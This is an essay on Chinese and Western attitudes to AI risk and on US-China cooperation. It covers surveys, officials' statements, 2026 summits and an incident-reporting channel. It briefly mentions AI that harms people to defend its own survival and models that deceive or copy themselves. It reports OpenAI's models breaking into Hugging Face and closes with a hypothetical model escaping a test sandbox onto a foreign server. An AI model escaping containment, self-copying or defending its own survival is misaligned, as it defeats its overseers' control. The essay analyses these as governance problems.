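Most of the Chinese speakers, whether or not they are alarmed, assume that people can control AI. Liu Qingfeng proposed insurance and an early-warning system for job losses, and Gong Ke wanted rules like those for aircraft. Even the scientists who wrote in 2021 that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default recommended a controlled one. Zhang Bo and Zeng Yi, however, do not think anyone has a reliable way to control a machine smarter than people.

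They usually expect the state to govern AI. Some Chinese parents told The New York Times (*Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*, 2026) that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not permit anything harmful. That trust is reasonable for content, which regulators test closely, but much less so for dangers the tests do not cover. Lao was unusual in asking whether the authorities could be trusted.

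Many speakers also treat development as a duty. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces this attitude to the role of science and technology in rescuing China from foreign aggression and internal collapse. Chen Deli of DeepSeek expected AI to shake society to its core, but did not suggest that his company stop building it. Zhou Zhihua is the clearest dissenter, since he saw no need for anyone to build AGI.

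Scientists spoke about loss of control and catastrophe well before company heads did. In July 2026, MIRI collected statements to show that China was willing to cooperate on AI. It quoted officials and scholars but no head of a Chinese AI company, although it would presumably have welcomed such a quote. But Jack Ma and Kai-Fu Lee were already warning about job loss in 2017, when most officials were still calm about it.

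American companies talk much more openly than Chinese ones about losing control of AI, and their researchers are often more worried than academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Those at the companies said they regularly discussed AI improving itself, with their bosses' encouragement. Academics were more sceptical, and one said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The sample is small and far from random, since 182 people were invited and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations. Hinton, Bengio and Russell are prominent exceptions among academics. But the finding fits the public record, since Altman, Amodei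 and Musk have all warned about AI while building it.

### Differences by period and profession

Speakers at Boao between 2015 and 2017 mostly argued about whether machines could become conscious. Over the next few years, disputes about face scans, robot dogs and lost jobs concerned machines that already existed or soon would. The release of ChatGPT then led people to discuss catastrophe again, and by 2026 official documents were describing early signs of it.

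Chinese officials became more worried about jobs and about catastrophe in the same years, which shows that the two concerns can grow together. Some Western critics say that talk of catastrophe distracts people from existing harms. They could still be right, since officials might have done even more about jobs if they hadn't also been worried about catastrophe.

Profession shaped how people framed AI risk at least as much as period did. Lao and Guo Bing, both lawyers, asked who had authorised a system and how people could challenge it. Computer scientists asked whether a machine would keep behaving as designed. Company heads talked mostly about workers, customers and competitors. A Chinese computer scientist such as Yao therefore often describes AI risk more like Bengio than like Pony Ma.

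### Collected statements on extreme risk

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compares public statements by experts and officials in the two countries. Wasil and Durgin first searched for the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, and used the results to find more search terms, including those for "existential risk" and "alignment". They favoured statements by officials and by academics at institutions that advise the government. They followed a similar procedure for the United States, concentrating on policymakers and testimony to Congress.

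Some Chinese and Western arguments about AI risk are very similar. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua said in 2023 that humankind, given the choice, might have done best never to discover uranium and radium. Fang Binxing, a specialist in network security, wrote in 2020 that AI systems willing to harm people to defend their own "right to survive" would be a disaster for humanity. US Congressman Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction was too large to ignore.

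Wasil and Durgin also found an important difference between Chinese and Western framings. A 2024 Chinese standard tells companies to be careful with models that can deceive people or copy themselves, but it also lists incitement to overthrow the socialist system among the main risks. It requires companies to suspend users who try five times in a day to obtain illegal or "unhealthy" content. According to the China Media Project, ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 safety pledge contributed to the related standards issued in March 2025, so they had to deal with both meanings of *anquan*, safety and security, at once.

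The method cannot show how common any view is, because Wasil and Durgin kept only statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security. If half the experts in one country had warned about extinction and only 2% in another, collecting ten warnings from each country would still produce two equally alarming lists. Starting the search from the term for AGI makes the problem worse, since people who think AGI is a fantasy have less reason to write about it.

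Wasil and Durgin acknowledge this, calling their method subjective and saying they did not try to describe the debate over how likely the risks are. They still refer to an "influential minority" of worried Chinese scholars, which may well be right, but their search could not establish it. They do show that people close to the Chinese government had made these arguments by 2024.

### The students at Tsinghua and Peking universities

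Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities about AI in April 2024, about half from each. They recruited through online forums open only to current students and paid each participant 3 to 20 yuan. They compared the answers with American polls from 2022 and 2023.

| Question | Chinese students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI do more good than harm? | 80% yes, 7% no | 35% saw more benefits than drawbacks |
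| Should large AI projects pause for six months? | 35% yes, 43% no | 51–61% yes, 19–25% no |
| Should the government regulate AI? | 85% yes | 55–82% yes, depending on the wording |
| Will AI become more intelligent than people? | 50% yes | 67% thought it at least moderately likely |
| How worried are you about AI's effect on your life? | 49% little or not at all | 72% little or not at all |

The students were more positive about AI than the Americans and less willing to pause it, but they were also more likely to worry about its effect on their own lives. Approval of AI is therefore a poor guide to whether someone feels safe. The comparison is rough because the students came from two elite universities, while the Americans were adults of all ages who had been surveyed a year or more earlier and sometimes asked different questions.

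People who oppose a pause may still support safety rules. In a separate Chinese poll by Zeng's Center for Long-term AI, 27 per cent supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but 91 per cent wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in public-facing services.

Of the students, 17 per cent were worried that AI could threaten the human race, and 64 per cent were not. Asked what was most likely to cause human extinction, they put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also put AI last when asked a nearly identical question, so this ranking isn't distinctively Chinese.

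When the students ranked the risks of AI itself, surveillance and loss of privacy got the most first-place votes, with 27 per cent. Existential risk got the second most, even though so few students were worried about it. Some students may have ranked the risks by how bad they would be rather than how likely they were.

Participants chose surveillance, the risk most closely connected with the state, even though they had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, which could have discouraged criticism of the authorities. This result is also some evidence against Robin Li's claim that Chinese people are less sensitive about privacy. Sixty-one per cent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 26 per cent agreed. These answers need more caution because the Chinese government also favours cooperation, so some students may have given the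 answer they thought was expected.

### Researchers and the wider public

Surveys of AI researchers have measured concern about existential risk in different ways. In Zeng's 2021 survey, 68 per cent of Chinese participants thought strong AI posed an existential risk. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked 4,260 researchers around the world what worried them most, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. Both figures could be right, because a researcher can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still worry more about fraud.

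The difference is not evidence of how Chinese and Western views compare. About 8 per cent of the researchers who told O'Donovan and colleagues where they worked, some 300 people, were in China. The survey was in English only, and the report has no separate results for those in China. Asking Chinese and Western researchers the same question in their own languages would be far more useful.

International polls of the public are clearer. Malay Mail (2026) reports that in an Ipsos survey of 23,532 adults in 32 countries, 85 per cent of Chinese participants thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 44 per cent in Western Europe and 38 per cent in the United States. In an Ipsos survey published in January 2022, before ChatGPT, the figures were 78 per cent in China and 35 per cent in the United States. The gap between the two countries grew only from 43 to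 47 points while the technology changed greatly.

Ipsos conducted its 2026 survey online, so in China it probably reached city dwellers and graduates more easily than villagers. The survey also asked about products and services, and a person can like a translation app and still fear superintelligence. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) notes that excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common worldwide, and that many people feel both.

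A smaller study suggests that Chinese optimism about AI doesn't come from ignoring its risks. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) asked 52 people in Germany and 60 in China to rate short scenarios about AI's future for risk, benefit and overall value. The Chinese participants were more optimistic, but in a statistical model of their overall value ratings, perceived risk counted almost as much as perceived benefit, with weights of −0.46 and +0.48. For the Germans, benefit (+0.72) counted about twice as much as risk (−0.34). These were convenience samples, far too small to represent the two countries.

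### Technical lag

The public's optimism and the company heads' silence may have different causes. One possible cause is that China has been behind in AI, and people who have not built the most powerful systems may not feel the danger, as Eric Xu suggested in September 2026. Field and colleagues offer some support for this. A researcher who had left a leading AI company told them that people inside such companies think differently from academics largely because they have seen the rapid progress at first hand. Their participants also described scepticism like China's in Germany and Britain, which have fewer leading laboratories than the United States.

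The timing fits too, because official Chinese warnings became stronger as Chinese models improved. By early 2026, new Chinese models were within a few per cent of the leading American ones, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

But experience of powerful AI doesn't explain the differences between professions within China. If it were enough to cause alarm, DeepSeek's engineers should be more worried than Yao. Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen warned about AGI in 2021, when nobody in China had anything close to it. The people who now build the country's best models are nearer the frontier than any professor, yet most of them say less about catastrophe.

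### Limits on public speech

Yaqiu Wang argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) that the Chinese debate is quiet because of "control, not consent". Censors have removed articles that asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", cut off from foreign tools. After Lao criticised a proposed national internet identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Independent unions and digital rights groups, which voice much of the criticism of AI in the United States, cannot operate freely in China.

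Company heads also have reasons to be cautious. Jack Ma largely vanished from public view after he criticised financial regulators in 2020. Later, the authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while they investigated its sale to Meta. In *Mandate of AI*, the technology writer Afra Wang describes the result as a division of labour in which the state defines the future and the industry helps carry it out. Under that arrangement, an executive who speculated about the fate of humanity would be taking on the state's role.

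Restrictions on speech explain very well why company heads avoid discussing government surveillance and why engineers do not protest against military work, but they explain much less about what people say about superintelligence. The authorities have let Yao and Zeng warn of extinction for years, and *Qiushi* has printed a similar warning. Yaqiu Wang also accepts that people can discuss job losses and scams, particularly when they present these as matters of responsible governance. Fear of punishment is also unlikely to be why students ranked AI below climate change as a cause of extinction, since the same students named surveillance as their chief worry about AI.

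### Competition and the focus on applications

Chinese technology companies compete fiercely to put AI into shopping, maps and food delivery. Driverless taxis run in more than a dozen cities. Bai Guo, a professor at a Shanghai business school, told The New York Times that people notice these benefits, while unemployment and inequality still feel remote.

Sheehan told the Center for Humane Technology's podcast in 2025 that the founders of the leading American laboratories believed AGI would quickly turn into superintelligence, bringing either immense benefits or human extinction. Chinese officials, by contrast, mostly ask what AI can do for the economy and the Party. The analyst Selina Xu noted on the same programme that the government's AI+ plan does not mention AGI. Sheehan added that a country short of advanced chips would hardly tell local officials to spread them across factories and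 hospitals if it wanted to concentrate them on one giant AGI project. He could not rule out a secret project, but his argument is good evidence of the government's priorities in 2025.

This explanation fits the Boao panellists, who were selling AI products, and the quarrel over the Doubao phone, which was largely about customers. It does not fit DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu in 2026. Their leaders openly pursue AGI, superintelligence or self-training models but seldom talk about extinction, so ambitions as large as those of American companies evidently don't lead to American-style warnings by themselves.

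Business interests influence the Western framing too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argued that either America or its adversaries would own AI. Both companies won lucrative defence contracts. They warned about China rather than about losing control of AI, and used that warning to argue for building faster.

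### Philosophical traditions

Bing Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, looks for the cause much further back, in Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism. She directs the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, which began bringing AI scientists and Chinese philosophers together in late 2017. She argues that none of the three traditions places human beings above everything else. Daoist stories are full of immortals, so an AI could be "just another form of super-being". The *Book of Changes* teaches that everything is always changing, which may make an uncertain future less frightening. All three traditions also tell people to improve themselves first, so the remedy for dangerous AI begins with better human beings.

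Some of the Chinese speakers do sound like this. Huang Tiejun hoped in 2015 that humanity would merge into something more magnificent. Zeng has asked why a superintelligence should be kind to people if people are not kind to other forms of life, but he draws a frightening conclusion from this. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, whom ChinAI's *The Bostrom of China* introduces as highly influential, also regards superintelligence as an existential risk. And the official principle that AI must always stay under human control places humans above AI.

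Song concedes that Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed, because robots that care for the old threaten the family duties on which Confucianism rests. She also concedes that a human-centred outlook is now widespread in industrialising China. Big Think adds that early thinkers in these traditions often criticised machines. In the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*, a gardener refuses a device for drawing water because, he says, people who use machines acquire the hearts of machines.

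The traditions also long predate 2022, so they can't explain why Chinese officials became more worried after that year. They may affect how people describe AI, but there is little evidence that they determine how much people fear it.

### Economic optimism

People who have seen technology improve their lives have good reason to expect the next technology to do the same. Afra Wang's grandmother once walked for five hours to buy a clock so her children would get to school on time. She now shops on her phone, and delivery drones fly over her flat.

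This is the best explanation of the opinion polls because it also works outside China. Ipsos finds that people in Latin America, like those in Asia, tend to be positive about AI, though few Latin Americans have been influenced by Daoism. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2021 study of eight countries in which excitement was the dominant response in India, Brazil and Nigeria, and worry in the United States, Canada and Australia. The explanation also fits Jack Ma's cheerful prediction of a 12-hour work week and officials' initial calm about job losses.

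China's recent slowdown is a harder test. Approval of AI rose from 78 to 85 per cent between the two Ipsos surveys, although growth had weakened and youth unemployment had reached a record under the new counting method. Perhaps decades of improvement outweigh a few bad years. But officials and policy advisers became more worried about jobs as the economy weakened.

The slowdown also makes it hard to separate the economic explanation from the one based on technical lag. Carnegie Endowment researchers noted in 2025 that confidence in Chinese AI had recovered while the economy remained weak, the first time since 2017 that the two had moved in opposite directions. Greater confidence would normally lead to tighter control and a weak economy to a push for growth, and the government has since done some of both.

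### Western sceptics

The West is not united in alarm either. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87 per cent of AI researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, while 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. The chief worry was malicious use for 11 per cent, misuse for 10 per cent, misinformation for 9 per cent and jobs for 7 per cent. Existential risk came far down the list, and a further 4 per cent named alignment and control. A quarter of those who gave a country worked in the United States and 11 per cent in Britain, so the low figure for existential risk can't be attributed to researchers in China.

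Only about 5 per cent of the people invited completed the survey. They answered in the summer of 2024, when AI was much weaker, and a survey taken after the break-in at Hugging Face might well give a different answer. O'Donovan and colleagues also openly want to correct what they see as an excessive focus on speculative dangers. However, they cite another survey, in which 76 per cent of 475 members of an American-based AI association thought that scaling up existing methods alone was unlikely to produce AGI.

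Western sceptics do not all agree either. Chollet expects diminishing returns to slow any machine that tries to improve itself. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as "normal technology", whose effects depend mainly on how people use it. David Sacks objected more to Anthropic's motives than to the science, much as Global Times did. Chinese critics who present Amodei's fears as the American position overlook these sceptics.

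Some people are hard to assign to either side. Andrew Ng, for example, dismissed fears of evil AI to American audiences while working for Baidu.

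## What agreement and disagreement mean for safety cooperation

If Chinese and American leaders describe an AI risk in similar words, their governments might be more likely to act on it together. Different words might also stop them from acting, but either claim could be true without the other. The two governments can both promise to keep AI under human control and then do nothing. They can also reach an agreement while calling the technology by different names, as they did in September 2026.

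Whether two governments agree enough to act together depends partly on the action. They may agree enough to tell each other about accidents but not nearly enough to limit the training of their best models. Telling a rival about an accident is somewhat embarrassing. Limiting training could hurt a government badly, and it would want proof that its rival had done the same.

### The case for a shared fear

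In 2024 Sheehan said that even narrow technical cooperation first requires recognition of a common threat, and he thought such recognition was closer than a year before. A government that does not believe a model could escape control has no reason to test for that or to warn anyone if one did. Such a government will also tend to see a rival's warnings as a trick, as Global Times did with Amodei's essay.

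Statements that MIRI collected in July 2026 suggest that the concern has reached people far more powerful than the scientists. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang, the second-ranking member of the Party's top committee, asked for a global framework on AI as soon as possible.

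But Ding wanted countries to write the rules under the United Nations, and President Trump opposes global rules, so the two would disagree about who should deal with a danger even if both feared it. When Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

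### Two meanings of a promise

Colville of the China Media Project thinks Western researchers have exaggerated how much they and China agree. He names Sheehan, Singer and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Colville objects that *anquan*, the Chinese word for "safety", also covers political control, and he tested three Chinese chatbots to show what this means in practice.

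A user asked models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and said the government was working hard to preserve every ethnic group's culture. Alibaba's model recommended some but also praised the government's work. When he asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's model replied that no such process existed. Zhipu regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety.

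These answers are good evidence of censorship, but they don't show whether Zhipu has tested how much its models could help someone make biological weapons. A company can censor its models and also test them for this risk. The government-guided AI Safety Governance Framework has covered machines that copy themselves since 2024. Colville himself thinks scientists and officials are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks.

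His point matters more for the wording of an agreement. If both governments promised to report "AI *anquan* incidents", Chinese officials could reasonably ask why Washington had not reported an American chatbot for calling Taiwan a country. Negotiators can avoid this by describing the event instead, for example "a model copied itself to a computer outside the laboratory", which means the same in both languages.

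### Whether the warnings are sincere

Another doubt is that Chinese officials talk about safety mainly to gain standing abroad. That could explain why they signed the Bletchley Declaration, which required no concessions from them. They might also want something in return. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) warned Washington not to loosen chip controls in exchange for Beijing's promises on safety. He thought safety work would fail if China did it half-heartedly as a concession, and that the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials wanted only that trade.

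The strongest evidence against these doubts is what China has done at home, such as issuing the agent guidelines of May 2026, and what its scientists have told Chinese audiences. Neither proves that the leadership is deeply worried, and an official can be both worried about AI and eager for international standing.

Sincerity matters most for promises that nobody can check. Washington can test Beijing's promise to answer a hotline by calling it, but it would need either inspectors or a great deal of trust to rely on a promise that no Chinese company will train a model above a certain size. Wanting international standing gives a government good reason to keep promises that others can verify, but little reason to keep the rest.

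Chinese officials have similar reasons to be suspicious. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Sheehan thinks the two governments can talk usefully without trusting each other. The Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously", but in a long conversation they can often tell whether those officials have thought hard about it. Such a conversation is a fair test of what officials know but a much weaker test of conduct, because a ministry's expert could explain perfectly how to test a model for dangerous biological capabilities while a company in Hangzhou skipped the test.

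### The nuclear precedent

During the Cold War, the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing accidental nuclear detonations. An accidental explosion could have started a war, so safer Soviet weapons made Americans safer too. In 1971, the two countries promised to keep improving their own safeguards and to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war.

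Sheehan's 2026 proposal, "AI safety in parallel", resembles that last promise. Each country would make its own AI safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and the two would exchange warnings and some testing methods. He thinks American researchers have more experience testing for dangerous abilities, while Chinese regulators have run compulsory registration and testing of models for four years. He treats binding agreements as a bonus. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adopts the idea and suggests also exchanging ways to keep models inside safe environments.

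Daniel Castro of ITIF, an American technology think tank, makes a similar case in China Daily. ITIF's *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025) summarises his argument that the two countries can do joint research, report incidents and test models without having the same laws. Castro's model is the joint work by American and Soviet laboratories on reactor safety and securing nuclear material. But the main laboratory programme on nuclear material began in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so it is better evidence of what former rivals can do than of what the United States and China can do now.

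Such exchanges of safety knowledge can also make a rival stronger. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) examines this problem for AI. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that if a technique makes a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. The effects of most techniques are harder to quantify. A good test of whether a model can design a pathogen has to identify the most important steps, which a developer could then train a model to perform. Containment methods seem safer to share, because learning how a rival contains its models does not make one's own more capable.

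The United States had to make this judgement about China in the 1990s, when Chinese officials asked for help with the devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Clinton administration refused because it thought helping would reveal too much about American weapon design. The Soviet case therefore shows that rivals can share safety technology, but it isn't evidence that they usually will.

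Unlike nuclear weapons, which governments owned, most of the leading AI models belong to companies. And Sheehan acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet invented an AI safety technology comparable to the safety devices on nuclear weapons.

American and Soviet leaders disagreed about almost everything, but both believed that a nuclear weapon could go off by accident and that this would be terrible. Some people cite the precedent to argue that rivals need no shared beliefs, but it shows only that they can cooperate with very few. A shared belief about one kind of event is much less than a common view of AI, and it is probably enough for a promise to report accidents.

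### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

At Bletchley in November 2023, China, the United States and the other signatories declared that many AI risks "are best addressed through international cooperation". The next meeting did not go well, which suggests that similar words do not readily lead to joint action.

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. In its account of the talks, the American side said its delegation had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side used its account to object to American restrictions on China's AI industry and to call for the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance. In May 2026, Singer of the Carnegie Endowment described the earlier dialogues as failures but thought a new one could be different.

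The Geneva talks suggest that using similar words about AI risk is not enough for cooperation. They are only limited evidence for Colville's argument about the two meanings of *anquan* ("safety" and "security"), because the dispute was more about chips and misuse than about what the word means.

Six months later, in Lima, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They were able to agree partly because the promise covered only one decision, which neither army was eager to give to a machine. The promise was also easy to make because it didn't require either country to accept inspections or give up a weapon.

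The promise covers less than it seems to. An AI system could still analyse radar signals and produce a warning that missiles will land in ten minutes. A president would make the decision, as promised, but would have little time to check whether the warning was wrong.

### The two records of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Beijing meeting, their governments agreed to start a new dialogue on AI, which officials held in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called it the countries' first, although their officials had met in Geneva two years earlier.

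Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on a channel for AI incidents during talks before the Washington summit, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (Hürriyet Daily News) reported that economic officials meeting in New York also discussed sharing risk information and giving early warning of threats.

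Trump, by contrast, said publicly on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The White House announced the incident channel the next day.

Each government published its own account. The Chinese account, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American wording. For November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports the American account, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

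| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks, September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, November | People should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI | AI should always remain under human control; nothing specific on military use |

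The difference between "SI" and "AI" is smaller than it looks, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, including today's chatbots. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese list does not include this agreement.

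The channel is the best evidence that governments can agree on something modest without using the same words. They agreed to it while the American president was publicly rejecting guardrails, so the agreement evidently didn't require two equally alarmed leaders. Shared fear could still have come first, because the officials below Trump may well have been worried, especially after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. In that case, the fear that matters is the negotiators', which presidents' speeches don't reliably show.

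In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. Some experts still valued the working groups because they might keep problems from escalating. The two armies also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Chinese officials continued to treat bilateral talks as only part of governing AI worldwide. When a journalist asked on 28 September whether dialogue with Washington would be enough, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said China was willing to keep talking but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported that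 in October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries had a responsibility to govern AI together and should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". Trump's opposition to global regulation is a much greater obstacle to this global approach than any disagreement about what AI might do.

The record of the Shenzhen meeting is less certain than that of the Washington one. BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Udinmwen noted that neither government had explained how people would stay in charge of military AI. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention guardrails, the incident channel or the dialogue due that month.

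The Chinese account is short, and its omission of the guardrail does not amount to a denial. But a guardrail recorded by only one government is weak, because Beijing can later say that it agreed only to communicate. The wording on military decisions is also vaguer than the Lima promise. It is clear what launching a nuclear weapon means, but a "major" decision could be bombing a city or choosing a single target.

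The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant, who thought both sides might build trust by starting with easier subjects, such as farm trade. The *Qiushi* essay had advised a similar approach for AI.

### If a model escaped in Hangzhou

Imagine a company in Hangzhou is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills on computers cut off from the internet. One Saturday night the model finds an unknown flaw, gets out and starts running commands on a rented server in Virginia. An engineer notices three hours later. Nobody told the model to do this, and it has not yet damaged anything.

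Under the arrangements announced so far, the news would probably travel like this:

1. The engineer tells the company's managers, who shut the model down and try to find out whether it left a copy elsewhere.
2. The company decides whether to tell the internet regulator. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in many cases within four hours. But the rules grade incidents largely by the damage, such as how many people's data leaked, so a harmless escape might not qualify.
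3. The regulator tells whichever Chinese office runs the incident channel, and that office decides whether to call Washington.
4. American officials find the owner of the server and pass on the warning.

Any of these people could stop the message. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents are serious enough for the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. The company could reach the server's owner much faster by writing directly, but a 2021 Chinese regulation forbids anyone to give details of an undisclosed software flaw to foreigners other than the maker of the flawed product. The company could probably warn the owner about the intruder but not explain how it got out.

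Several disagreements common in speeches about AI would hardly matter that night. An official who expects superintelligence next year and one who thinks it impossible would both want the model off the server. Whether they called it AI or SI would not matter much either.

The difference between misuse and loss of control would matter. In September Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). If officials defined an incident only as misuse, they would have no reason to call about Hangzhou, where nobody misused anything. Xi's words in Shenzhen about keeping AI under human control would cover the case much better.

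The two meanings of *anquan*, "safety" and "security", would matter most. To the Americans, commands from a Chinese company's network would look like Chinese hacking. If officials in Beijing treated the escape as an accident, a quick call could prevent a misunderstanding. If they treated it as a matter of state security, they might keep it secret for a week. By then Washington might have blamed the Chinese government and begun to retaliate, and a truthful explanation would sound like an excuse.

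Chinese officials would also have to consider how Washington might use the admission. The *Qiushi* website had used OpenAI's disclosure in July against the American government, and they could expect similar treatment. A promise not to exploit each other's reports for propaganda might therefore help the channel more than a joint statement about superintelligence, though it would be hard to make newspapers and politicians keep it.

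Negotiators could remove much of the remaining uncertainty by agreeing on a list of events that would require a call, as the Americans and Soviets did in 1971. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the September dialogue establish a way to define urgent safety concerns. One entry might require a call whenever a model reaches a computer in the other country and its developer cannot confirm within an hour that it has stopped. The caller would give the time, the addresses of the affected machines and a way to recognise the model, but not the model itself or how it escaped. An official could apply that rule without deciding whether the model was conscious, how near superintelligence was or which sense of *anquan* applied.

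In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. A practice call on a Saturday night would quickly show whether anyone answers who has the authority to wake the right people. The Americans might need to make the real call, since foreign testers caught Moonshot's Kimi K3.
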